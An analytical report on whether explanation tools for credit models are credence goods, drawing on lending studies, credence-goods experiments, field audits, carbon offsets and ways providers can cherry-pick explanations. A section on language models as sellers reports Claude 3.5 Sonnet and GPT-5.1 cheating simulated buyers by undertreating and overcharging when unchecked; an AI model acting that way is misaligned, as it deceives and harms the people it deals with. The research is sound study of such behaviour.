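The study would have been little help to a lender choosing a vendor. The researchers did not aim to find the best or worst product, and they replaced the companies' names with labels. They also changed the labels between parts of the report, so a reader who guessed a company's identity in one part could not use the guess in another. They said they did this to keep the companies anonymous and their methods confidential. Companies might not have taken part otherwise, and those that volunteered are unlikely to have been the worst in the market.

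The report does describe the method behind each group of results, so a lender could ask its vendor whether the tool sorts SHAP values by size alone, and be wary if it does. The answer is not a general ranking of products, since FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) stresses that no technique or tool was best for every regulatory task.

The study is more than three years old, and the vendors may have changed their products since. It covered only attributions for models that read tables of credit data, not written reasons from a language model or readings of a network's internal activity. The models had also been revised much less than a real lender's would be. Because the correct explanations weren't known, the tests could show that one tool's reasons were better than another's or than random ones, but not that any tool had found the most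 important inputs.

### What the 38 percent counts

Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined 18 "AI governance tools" and found fault with 7 of them, or just over 38 percent. This figure is also sometimes cited as evidence that commercial explanation tools are poor, but it is not a failure rate for those tools.

The 18 were mostly publications and programs from governments and international bodies, including questionnaires and written guidance. Kaye and Dixon counted one as faulty if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME, or a fairness measure based on the American four-fifths rule. That rule, from 1978, treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. It is criticized because people now apply it outside employment and outside the United States. Critics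 object to SHAP and LIME because they explain single outputs and can mislead when used to explain a complex model as a whole.

The seven cases vary widely. Singapore's AI Verify is software with a component that runs SHAP. Chile's standard terms for public contracts only mention LIME as something bidders could use. The US Government Accountability Office is listed because it gave a fairness toolkit as an example. That case has nothing to do with explanations, so only six cases are relevant here. Singapore's monetary authority is listed although it warned in one document that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". The catalogue of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts as one tool but has 15 entries of the kind Kaye and Dixon object to.

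The count therefore shows how far certain methods have spread in official advice, but gives little evidence of how well anyone used them. In the lending study, the best and second-best groups of tools both ran on SHAP, so this count would treat them alike. A buyer can learn more from how the publishers check the tools they list. Kaye and Dixon found that some publishers had assessed their tools for quality, often without following a recognised standard, and others had not. When Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, put the criticism to the OECD, Karine Perset, who led its work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns. She said that the organisation could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse them. A lender that picks a method because an official catalogue lists it may therefore be wrong to assume that anyone has checked it.

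### Do people notice bad advice?

Whether a bad tool survives in the market also depends on whether its users notice its flaws. The best evidence on this is indirect and comes from experiments on whether people can judge an algorithm's advice.

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, asked people to guess the number of dots in a picture. Each picture had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed. Participants made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. They did this for 16 rounds, with a new picture each time and a bonus for accuracy.

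The algorithm had a flaw that a person could understand. It counted the dots in three small areas of the picture and scaled the result up to the whole. But it sampled only the edges, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were consistently too low.

The researchers divided 1,263 participants into four groups. The first saw only the advice. The second also saw an explanation, in which squares on the picture marked the sampled areas and a text described the calculation. The third learned the correct number after each round, and the fourth got both the explanation and the correct number. The table converts the average results from logarithms into ratios, so 2 means a guess was double or half the number it was compared with.

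| What participants received | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer after each round | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

People who read the explanation relied less on the advice, as they should have if they had noticed the flaw. But their guesses were no more accurate, and on these figures were less accurate. This was partly because more people in the groups with an explanation entered zero or another absurdly low number. Excluding guesses below 100 reduces the harm but does not quite eliminate it, and the researchers conclude only that the explanation did not help. Learning the correct answer did help, but adding the explanation cancelled the gain, and the group given both did not do significantly better than the first group.

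This explanation faithfully described what the algorithm did and gave readers the information they needed to see the problem. Biermann and colleagues suggest that participants could detect the bias but could not correct it, because once they distrusted the advice they had no better information to use. A loan officer who learns from an accurate explanation that the model relies heavily on postcode may likewise know that something is wrong without knowing the applicant's actual risk.

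The benefit of seeing the correct answer is also hard to interpret. Someone told that the last picture had 2,000 dots learns something about the algorithm, but she also gets a good starting point for the next picture and can improve while ignoring the advice. A further group of 302 people provides better evidence that people can learn when to trust an algorithm. They received both the explanation and the answers, and their pictures alternated between the usual kind and ones with evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm was accurate. They followed the advice more closely when it was good.

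### Is algorithmic advice a credence good?

The experiment matters to the theory of credence goods because the researchers first claimed that algorithmic advice is one, then softened the claim. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), the earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract, as the first finding, that people in this setting cannot verify the algorithm's quality even after using it. By February 2025, the researchers had changed the title and moved the argument to an appendix. The main text of that version says only that one "might" consider such advice a credence good, and that the researchers put little weight on this because the result depends so much on the task.

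The softer version is easier to defend. The argument rests on the group that received only advice, who kept moving their guesses towards the algorithm through all 16 rounds. This doesn't necessarily mean they missed the bias. Moving towards the advice was sensible for many of them, because in 14 of the 16 rounds the biased algorithm was closer to the truth than the group's own first guesses were on average. It was clearly a mistake only for those whose first guess already lay between the advice and the true number. Some participants did notice the bias, and wrote afterwards that the algorithm's numbers seemed too low. Others thought they were too high.

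The group that learned the answers also shows that the advice could be checked once the researchers revealed the number of dots. Explanations are harder to check, because no one can reveal the true reasons for a refusal afterward. The experiment supports the view that users who are not told the right answers learn little from repetition. But it used the explanation as an aid to judging something else, and did not test whether people can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

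### Would a label help?

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how much it helps to tell buyers about quality they cannot see. Participants worked on three kinds of task, one of which was to spot fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of these systems were "lemons", the economists' word for bad products that look like good ones. The share of lemons was low, medium or high.

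Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well the system would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, and others saw only the accuracy score. A final group faced the high share of lemons and saw both scores.

Without any scores, people used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly over the rounds. Showing the accuracy score alone did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems when they delegated. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons were most common.

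The people who saw both scores had all the information they needed, and they avoided the lemons. But they delegated only about 58 percent of the decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, so they earned about a fifth less than they could have by always delegating. They did about as well as people who saw only accuracy in a market with few lemons.

This result is encouraging for labelling explanation tools, but the scores in the experiment were true and everyone knew what they meant. A vendor of explanations would have to say how it had measured faithfulness, and two competent testers can rank the same tools in opposite orders. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment could also see afterwards how good a system had been, although the simulated market was so large that this helped little with their next choice. A lender that buys explanations for refusal letters may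 never find out how good they were.

### Buyers with expert staff

Crowd workers spent an average of 14 minutes on the dot experiment and earned $2.33. A bank that has its own data scientists and compliance department, and spends months choosing software, could reasonably say that such results don't apply to it.

There is some evidence that experts do better. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Reverberi and colleagues in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, combined an AI system's advice with their own judgement much as a rational decision-maker would. The evidence on radiologists is more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that they made better decisions with an AI assistant when its signal was certain, but failed to adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. Erlei and colleagues point out that in both cases someone had already verified the general quality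 of the system, so the doctors only had to decide how far to trust it in a particular case. The studies therefore do not show that a lender's data scientists, who have to judge whether a tool is any good, can do so. The clinical-trial researchers mentioned earlier misread Shapley values near zero despite their expertise.

The lending study is more informative about firms, although it tested tools. The participating companies sell this kind of analysis. They had access to the models, knew that researchers would score the results, and chose how to produce the four reasons. Two of the five companies that produced reasons used approaches that performed much worse on complex models. This is partly excusable, because the bureau had masked inputs and parts of the exercise went beyond what several companies normally offer. Still, if specialists can submit reasons like these without noticing a problem,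 a lender's staff are unlikely to notice one by reading the reasons.

Buyers could find this by testing, which is the best argument that explanations need not be credence goods for every buyer. Neither of the two fidelity tests requires a known answer. A bank with its own model, a file of past applicants and a competent analyst could run both tests on the products it is considering and reject any that do no better than chance. Its expertise would make it harder to mislead, just as the physicians in the Swiss study of operations are harder to mislead than their patients. But it still could not tell whether the reasons given by the best-scoring tool were the true ones. A small lender that rents its model and its explanations from the same company may be unable to run either test without that company's help.

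## When do sellers treat buyers honestly if quality cannot be checked?

A lender that cannot test its vendor's explanations has to trust the vendor. Car owners and patients are often in the same position, and many get honest service, so some sellers must have a reason to be honest even when nobody can check their work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model to work out when sellers have such a reason.

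### Two problems, two treatments, three frauds

A buyer in the model has either a minor problem or a major one. He knows how common each is but not which one he has. The seller examines him to find out, then gives him a cheap treatment or an expensive one. The expensive treatment fixes either problem, while the cheap one fixes only the minor problem.

This gives the seller three ways to cheat. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to someone with the major problem, like a mechanic who adjusts an engine that needs replacing. Overtreatment means replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment. Overcharging means adjusting the engine but billing for a new one.

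The buyer can detect only undertreatment, because it leaves his problem unsolved. A seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, since billing for a new engine without installing it brings in as much money as installing one and costs her less.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that prices alone can make selfish sellers honest if three conditions hold:

- Buyers are similar, with the same chance of having the major problem and the same value for a repair.
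- Buyers are committed, so anyone who accepts a diagnosis also accepts the treatment from that seller.
- Either verifiability or liability holds. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment he received, so the seller cannot overcharge. Under liability, the seller has to provide a treatment that solves the problem, so she cannot undertreat.

Each of these rules blocks only one fraud directly. Prices have to take care of the rest.

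### How prices can remove the temptation

In the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, half the buyers have the major problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs her 6. A buyer or seller who does not trade gets 1.6. The seller posts a whole-number price for each treatment, and the buyer sees both prices before deciding whether to trade.

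With neither rule, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. This solves the buyer's problem half the time, so he expects to gain 5 minus that price. He will pay at most 3, because anything more leaves him with less than 1.6. But at a price of 3 the seller earns only 1, also below 1.6, so nobody trades, although honest trade would have made both better off.

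When the buyer can verify which treatment the seller provides, the seller must charge for that treatment, so her incentives depend on the mark-up (the price minus the cost).

| Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Mark-ups | What a selfish seller provides | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | always the cheap one | −1 | 4, if anyone buys |
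| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | always the expensive one | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | the one the buyer needs | 2 | 4 |

A buyer who can work out the mark-ups will refuse the prices in the top row. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 from either treatment, so she gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. These are also the most profitable prices that a careful buyer will accept, so a selfish seller will set them and have no incentive to cheat.

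The argument assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. It also assumes that buyers know her costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. They suggest that garages charging the same hourly rate for every job may be an example of equal mark-ups.

Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem, but the buyer can't see which treatment she used, so he expects her to charge the higher price every time. He will accept a price of up to 8. Since she gets 8 whichever treatment she provides, an unnecessary expensive one would cost her 4 more and bring in nothing extra, so she provides the cheapest treatment that works. If she posts 8 as the price of both treatments, she can't overcharge either. Her costs average 4, so she earns 4 and the buyer gains 2, the same as under verifiability.

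The single price depends on buyers staying with the seller who diagnoses their problem, because buyers with minor problems help pay for the major repairs. If a second diagnosis were cheap, a rival could attract those buyers by offering only the minor repair at a lower price. Some buyers would then pay for two diagnoses. Honest treatment also depends on buyers being similar. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a monopolist whose buyers differ may offer two price lists. Buyers who probably have a minor problem get an honest diagnosis, while the others get the expensive treatment at a bargain price whether they need it or not.

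### What happened when people played the game

Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, 16 conditions in all, with 936 students. The students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. In the reputation conditions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how those sellers had treated others. In the competition conditions, buyers could choose among all four sellers instead of facing one at random.

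The table below gives the results without reputation or competition. The last column is the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | ruled out | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | ruled out | ruled out | 81% |

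Liability worked about as well as the model predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Liable sellers still overcharged most of the time, but this did little harm because their two prices were usually close together. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round on average and would have done better to stay out of the market. Buyers did pay more with liability, 7.8 on average instead of 7.1.

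Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely set equal mark-ups on the two treatments, which would have made it work. Only about 4 percent of their price pairs had equal mark-ups, and about 95 percent made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common pair, 6 and 8, rewards undertreatment, though it looks fair because an honest seller and her buyer would each earn 3 on average.

Even when sellers posted equal mark-ups, they overtreated 40 percent of the time. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 either way, but a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 if she treats him honestly and 2 if she overtreats him. A seller who cares only about her own earnings would have no preference, but one who resents earning less than her customer can reduce his gain to match hers without losing any money.

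*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) summarises a later study in which Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck pursued this explanation. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers in their experiment behaved as the standard selfish seller would. Others cared about their customers or about their own relative earnings. With neither liability nor verifiability, the model predicts the worst outcome, so kind sellers can only improve on it. In the 2011 experiment, 27 percent of sellers in that condition provided the right treatment in every round. Under verifiability with equal mark-ups, the model predicts the best outcome, which spiteful or envious sellers can only worsen. Such sellers do less damage under liability because undertreatment is impossible, and overtreating a buyer who will pay the same price anyway costs the seller money without hurting the buyer.

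Reputation increased buyers' trust but did not make sellers much more trustworthy. With neither rule in force, it raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Under the other rules, reputation alone had little effect.

Competition raised trade under every rule and lowered prices by about two units, but it did not eliminate undertreatment. With neither liability nor verifiability, undertreatment was 73 percent with competition and 53 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining verifiability, competition and reputation gave the best result without liability. Undertreatment fell to 36 percent, but the group achieved less than half of the possible gains, compared with 92 percent under liability and competition together.

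### Undercover buyers

Students playing for an average of 14 euros may not behave like professionals, so economists have also sent undercover customers to real sellers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review many of these studies. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dentists recommended it more often when he appeared to have lower social status.

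Taxi drivers in Athens also adjusted their behaviour to the passenger. Their detours were about twice as long for passengers who seemed not to know the city as for locals. When passengers seemed not to know the fare system, the rate of overcharging rose from 6 to 22 percent. In a later study, drivers overcharged 37 percent of passengers who said their employer would reimburse the fare, compared with 20 percent of others.

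Austrian computer repair shops charged about 70 euros on average for a test repair, but over 80 percent more if the customer said that insurance would pay. They added unnecessary parts and billed for hours they hadn't worked. In a survey, such shops usually explained that insured customers care less about the cost. A German study found that customers who suggested a wrong diagnosis paid about twice as much as those who suggested the right one or said nothing. In a study of American garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary.

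These cases involve more overtreatment than the laboratory experiments did. Dulleck and colleagues offer several reasons for this in medicine. Doctors often cannot set their own prices, and the fixed prices may reward the more expensive treatment. Insurers pay much of the bill, and an uncertain doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to overtreat. The field evidence on competition is mixed. German garages with more rivals nearby cheated less, but the number of dentists near a Swiss practice made no difference.

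### Language models as sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller, with the same values and costs as the 2011 experiment but only one round. When the model played both roles, no buyer approached a seller in any simulation without liability, but every buyer did with liability. The buyers' caution was reasonable, because sellers with no stated goal, or with instructions to maximise their own earnings, usually cheated when they could.

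Human buyers were more willing to take a risk, especially with human sellers. With neither rule, 66 percent approached a human seller, but 44 to 50 percent approached the model. Under liability, 77 or 78 percent approached each.

The most worrying case for a buyer came under verifiability, after Erlei gave the model 300 examples of earlier human choices. The model then charged 4 and 8, which are equal mark-ups, and attracted as many buyers as human sellers did. It gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it earned nothing extra by doing so. Equal mark-ups remove the financial motive to cheat, but they are weak evidence of honesty because a seller may cheat anyway.

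Disclosing the model's goal helped more. In another version of the experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When buyers could not see the goals, 53 percent picked a seller whose model maximised the seller's own earnings. When buyers could see the goals, that share fell to 11 percent, and the share who picked a model maximising the total earnings of buyer and seller rose from 20 to 58 percent. With neither rule in force, disclosure raised the group's income from about half of the maximum to about three quarters. But the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed goals were true. Erlei expects buyers to treat such statements mostly as empty claims unless regulation backs them up.

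Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 and added a 16-round version. Over time, most buyers entered the market because sellers cut their prices, but the sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about the buyer too. Buyers looked at the prices and ignored the mark-ups. Verifiability again did no better than having no rule.

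Both models are now old, and a sentence of instructions often changed how they behaved, so I would not use these results to predict how a current model would treat customers. They do show that replacing a human seller with software doesn't solve the buyer's problem.

### Does the model fit explanation tools?

Suppose the cheap treatment is a quick approximation, such as SHAP values from a small sample with the software's default settings. The expensive treatment is a validated analysis, in which specialists choose a rule for missing inputs that suits the lender's question, use a large enough sample and test the results on the lender's own model. A lender with a simple scoring formula may need only the approximation, while one with a neural network and hundreds of correlated inputs probably needs the validated analysis but may not know it.

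All three frauds have a counterpart among vendors of AI explanations. A vendor undertreats if it only runs the default settings on a neural network. It overtreats if it sells months of validation for a simple credit scorecard. It overcharges if it bills for a validated analysis but delivers the output of free code.

The commitment condition fits this market fairly well, because a lender that has connected a vendor's software to its credit model and its records cannot easily switch. The similarity condition fits badly, because buyers differ in expertise. A large bank with its own data scientists is like the local in the Athens taxi, and a small lender is more like the tourist.

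The lender can get at least some verifiability by requiring the vendor to hand over its settings, sample sizes and test results. A lender with access to the model can also rerun part of the work. These checks would make it much harder for the vendor to bill for an analysis it never did. But the lender still cannot tell from a record of the work whether the vendor did enough, and sellers in the 2011 experiment undertreated 60 percent of the time even though buyers could see which treatment they got.

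Equal mark-ups are also hard to recognise in this market, because lenders seldom know what validation costs a vendor. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which sellers have different costs and buyers can't observe each seller's costs. Not all sellers are then honest, even under verifiability, because some profit by copying other sellers' prices.

A flat subscription fee, such as a monthly price per user, also doesn't show that a vendor has no reason to skimp on quality, because a single price makes a seller honest only if she is liable. In the 2011 numbers, a seller who charges a flat price of 8 without liability makes a profit of 6 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. A software vendor can narrow this gap by spreading some of its testing costs over many customers, but it has to check explanations against each lender's model separately.

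A lender could instead pay one firm to say what analysis is needed and another to do it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a laboratory test of this approach in which participants played doctors and patients. Separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent, so the overall gain was small and not statistically significant. That result would be worse for explanations, because undertreatment is the fraud that leaves applicants with false reasons.

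The remaining remedy is liability, which worked best in the experiments. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) points out that economists who model these markets have generally assumed either liability or verifiability to keep the market from breaking down. But liability requires the buyer to be able to tell when a treatment has failed, and a lender that sends out refusal letters usually can't. Even if the vendor had a duty to provide a sufficient explanation, the lender would seldom see any sign that it should complain.

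The 2011 experiment did not face this difficulty because its software prevented liable sellers from choosing an insufficient treatment, so nobody had to notice or prove a failure. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, since a court may be unable to verify an outcome that the buyer can observe, such as a patient's continuing pain. The lender is worse off than this patient because it cannot observe the failure.

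Buyers in an unregulated market also have less power to punish bad sellers when they cannot see failures. In the experiment, when sellers faced neither liability nor competition, buyers traded again in the next round 57 percent of the time after a sufficient treatment, but only 32 percent after an insufficient one. A lender that never learns of a failure has no reason to buy less.

The model also assumes that sellers diagnose every problem perfectly and at no cost, so every wrong treatment is deliberate. But a vendor of explanations may not know whether its own output is faithful, as the weaker entries in the lending study suggest. A conscientious vendor could therefore undertreat its customers by mistake, and disclosing its good intentions would not help.

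Debugging is closer to the car-repair case, because the lender can make part of the fee depend on whether the model's errors fall. For refusal letters, the lender would have to create its own test. It could plant a fault in a copy of its model and withhold payment if the tool missed it. The vendor would then have a reason to work thoroughly, at least on the kinds of fault it expects the lender to plant.

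## Why would sellers overstate faithfulness, and why would buyers let them?

A lender can tell from a short demonstration whether a vendor's explanations are clear, quick and sensible, but testing whether they are faithful takes much more work. So a vendor will usually win more customers by making its explanations more plausible than by making them more faithful.

Customers pay for explanations. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an experiment in which the researchers began charging for an algorithm's financial advice on the last day. Participants offered more for advice that came with an explanation, and short, simple explanations raised their offers most. The effect of explanations based on individual features, which are closest to what SHAP vendors sell, was only marginally significant. The researchers link the result to trust, and a plausible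 explanation can win trust whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators who reviewed innovation proposals. AI systems that explained their recommendations could lead the evaluators to worse decisions than systems that only gave a recommendation. Wright notes that vendors increasingly advertise explainability as a "key differentiator".

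### When better quality loses money

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market for AI services in which few buyers can recognise quality. Its arithmetic applies equally well to explanation tools.

Two firms compete, and each can sell a basic tool or a better one. Some buyers find one firm more convenient, perhaps because its software fits their own, so a small price cut does not win the whole market. Let t = 5 measure the strength of these preferences. The better tool costs the firm c = 2 more per customer and is slower, which lowers its value to buyers by 1. Its greater accuracy is worth v = 10, but only a share λ of buyers understands this. The others notice only the price and the delay. On average, buyers think the better tool is worth Δ = 10λ − 1 more than the basic one.

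If both firms sell the basic tool, they charge 5, split the market and earn 2.5 each. If one firm switches to the better tool and spends nothing on certification, its profit before fixed costs is

(3t + Δ − c)² / 18t = (12 + 10λ)² / 90

| Buyers who understand quality | Better firm's price | Its market share | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.67 | 47% | 14²/90, about 2.2 |
| 30% | 7.00 | 50% | 15²/90, or 2.5 |
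| 100% | 9.33 | 73% | 22²/90, about 5.4 |

When 20 percent of buyers understand quality, the firm earns less from the better tool than the 2.5 it earns from the basic one, even if the better tool costs nothing to develop. It breaks even at 30 percent. Yet the better tool would still be worth having at 20 percent. Each customer who got it would gain 10 in accuracy and lose 1 in inconvenience, at a production cost of 2. Across the market, the gain would be about 3.3 before fixed costs, almost all of it for customers. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

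Firms in this model can advertise quality only through truthful certification, so none of them lie. But the same formula shows what a false claim could earn. If a firm keeps the basic tool but convinces a fifth of buyers that it is as accurate as the better one, buyers value it at 2 more on average. The firm has no extra costs, so it earns 17²/90, or about 3.2, while a rival that makes no such claim drops to 13²/90, or about 1.9. If both firms make the claim, the advantages cancel out and each earns 2.5 again. A firm that sells the basic tool therefore earns more by exaggerating, whatever the other firm does.

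These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what share of lenders can recognise a faithful explanation. The model also covers a single period, so firms in it cannot lose their reputations. It still suggests that vendors have more reason to invest in faithfulness when they sell debugging tools to AI developers, most of whom have expert staff, than when they sell refusal letters to small lenders.

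### Buyers who need a document

A lender that could recognise a faithful explanation might still not pay extra for one. The law requires it to give refused applicants reasons, so it needs something to put in the letter and show a regulator. False reasons harm the applicant, but the lender loses nothing if nobody objects.

Vendors' marketing suggests they think customers want help satisfying somebody else, such as a regulator, though some customers may also want accurate explanations. Zest AI's *So, you've made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* (2024) promotes automatically generated reports on how a credit model was built and validated, and calls this level of documentation "the basis for the compliant use of AI in lending". AWS's *Model Explainability*, a page about Amazon's SHAP-based service, argues that consumers and regulators must trust a model's predictions if they are to accept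 decisions based on them. Kumo, which sells prediction software, matches laws to levels of explanation and tells customers that American lending and anti-money-laundering rules "demand path-level traceability".

The people who would benefit most from faithful explanations are unlikely to pay much for them. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports a survey in which unsuccessful applicants strongly wanted explanations, but only 25 percent would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal one. One respondent pointed out that people without a job have no spare money to spend on finding out why they were rejected.

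The lender's own staff may not look closely either. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, people were less interested in an explanation when the AI's prediction matched what they expected. One said they might "not even waste my time" on it. A loan officer who already expected to refuse an applicant may likewise skip over the stated reasons.

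### Carbon offsets

The market for carbon offsets shows what can happen when buyers want a certificate more than the thing it certifies. A carbon credit represents one ton of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it, for example by protecting a forest. A company can buy credits to cancel its own emissions on paper. *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) classifies these credits as credence goods.

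Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi argue in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025) that many buyers have had little to gain from good credits or lose from bad ones. Every credit counts as one ton in a company's accounts, whatever its price. The seller of a poor project gets paid, and the buyer gets to call itself carbon neutral for less money. The organisations that write the rules for issuing credits also collect revenue based on the number issued, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025).

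Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 972 million tons of carbon credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued, which found that at least 812 million tons probably did not represent real emissions reductions. *Demand for low-quality offsets by major companies undermines climate integrity* found that the twenty companies that used the most voluntary offsets between 2020 and 2023 mostly bought cheap, low-quality ones. According to Romm and colleagues, 87 percent of those companies' offsets came from types of project with a higher risk of overstating their benefits.

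Price has not been a reliable guide to the quality of carbon credits. Delacote and colleagues report that the worst credits can still cost more than the best, although this has improved over the past two years. Buyers are also becoming more careful. E&E News' *Long maligned, the voluntary carbon market is embracing integrity* describes companies turning to independently rated projects after years of public criticism.

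Explanations are easier to check than offsets in one way. A lender can test an explanation by rerunning its model with a different income, but a forest credit is genuine only if someone would have cut down the trees without the payment, which nobody can observe. However, outside researchers could expose bad offsets partly because some information about the projects is public. They cannot check a lender's private model and its letters to applicants in the same way, so a lender has less reason to fear embarrassment.

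### Preferring not to know

Some people who use AI would rather not see an accurate explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender and allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80 percent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

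Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others a dollar only if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports that people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. That gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, so these participants were not avoiding explanations just to save time.

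The loan officers had a reason to avoid learning about the AI's bias. Those who learned that it had penalised a borrower for race or gender were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, which meant giving up the choice the AI rated most profitable. Chan also let other people penalise the officers, and they took 13.3 percent of the earnings of officers who had a stake in repayment and followed a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

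Refusing to look was therefore risky if anyone noticed. A loan officer would be safer with an explanation on file that mentioned only debt and income. Chan did not offer participants a misleading explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen one. But a lender with the same mixed motives would have little reason to pay for a tool that was better at revealing discrimination.

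A second experiment found a more innocent reason for weak demand, which is that people can fail to see how useful an explanation would be. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the bad rating, the rating was probably wrong. But participants offered 25.6 percent less than before. Their offers rose by 23.7 percent after someone explained this reasoning to them.

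The online participants played for a dollar at most, and a bank's compliance department has much more at stake. Still, the second result implies that even a buyer with nothing to hide may not recognize the value of a good explanation.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A provider that wants to avoid an awkward explanation can often choose another instead of inventing a false one. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) show how much choice it has. They took a refused applicant from a standard Australian credit dataset and ran ten programs that produce counterfactual explanations, meaning sets of changes to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision.

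One program found no answer, and the other nine gave very different ones. One changed only the entry for a bank account. Another changed the entry for other investments but not the one for the bank account. A third changed all fourteen entries, including the applicant's sex. By switching programs, a provider could put any of the inputs into this applicant's explanation.

Goethals and colleagues describe three ways for a provider to use this freedom without touching the model or the data.

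- It can change the method, for instance by replacing a simplified copy of the model with a chart that doesn't show the awkward pattern as clearly.
- It can keep the method and change the settings. A program called DiCE lets the user list the inputs that may appear in an explanation. If sex is not on the list, no explanation will ever mention it.
- It can run a method that uses random sampling again and again until it likes the answer. If a convenient explanation appears in one run out of ten, a provider that runs the program twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting it at least once.

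In each case the explanation can be technically correct, as in the earlier example of the bank that explains its refusal of a woman by citing her income but not her sex.

Besides avoiding a discrimination claim, a provider might want to blame an accident on the driver instead of the car's software, or to promote a political view. A hiring firm could tell an applicant that she needed to know the programming language Python, and show an advertisement for a Python course next to that explanation. A lender could suggest easy steps towards approval to people it wants as customers, and tell others to double their income. The model would still treat both groups as before, so an audit of its decisions would not reveal the different advice.

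Goethals and colleagues describe what providers could do, but don't report any provider doing it. Providers often have good reasons for the same choices. A lender may leave age off DiCE's list because applicants can't change their age. Having several explanations can even help an applicant if the lender sends her more than one. The danger is greatest when the lender and the applicant want different things and the lender alone chooses the explanation.

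### What vendors claim

Zest AI builds credit models for lenders and took part in the FinRegLab lending study. Its paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) defends the company's method in unusual detail. The paper calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain how machine-learning models make decisions, and dismisses two rival methods as inaccurate.

The first method, "drop one", removes a single input and measures how the score changes. Zest AI is right to object that this ignores inputs that act together, as the earlier case of the default and the court judgment shows. The second method is LIME. Zest AI criticizes it by citing the lending study, which supports the criticism for complex models but less clearly for simple ones.

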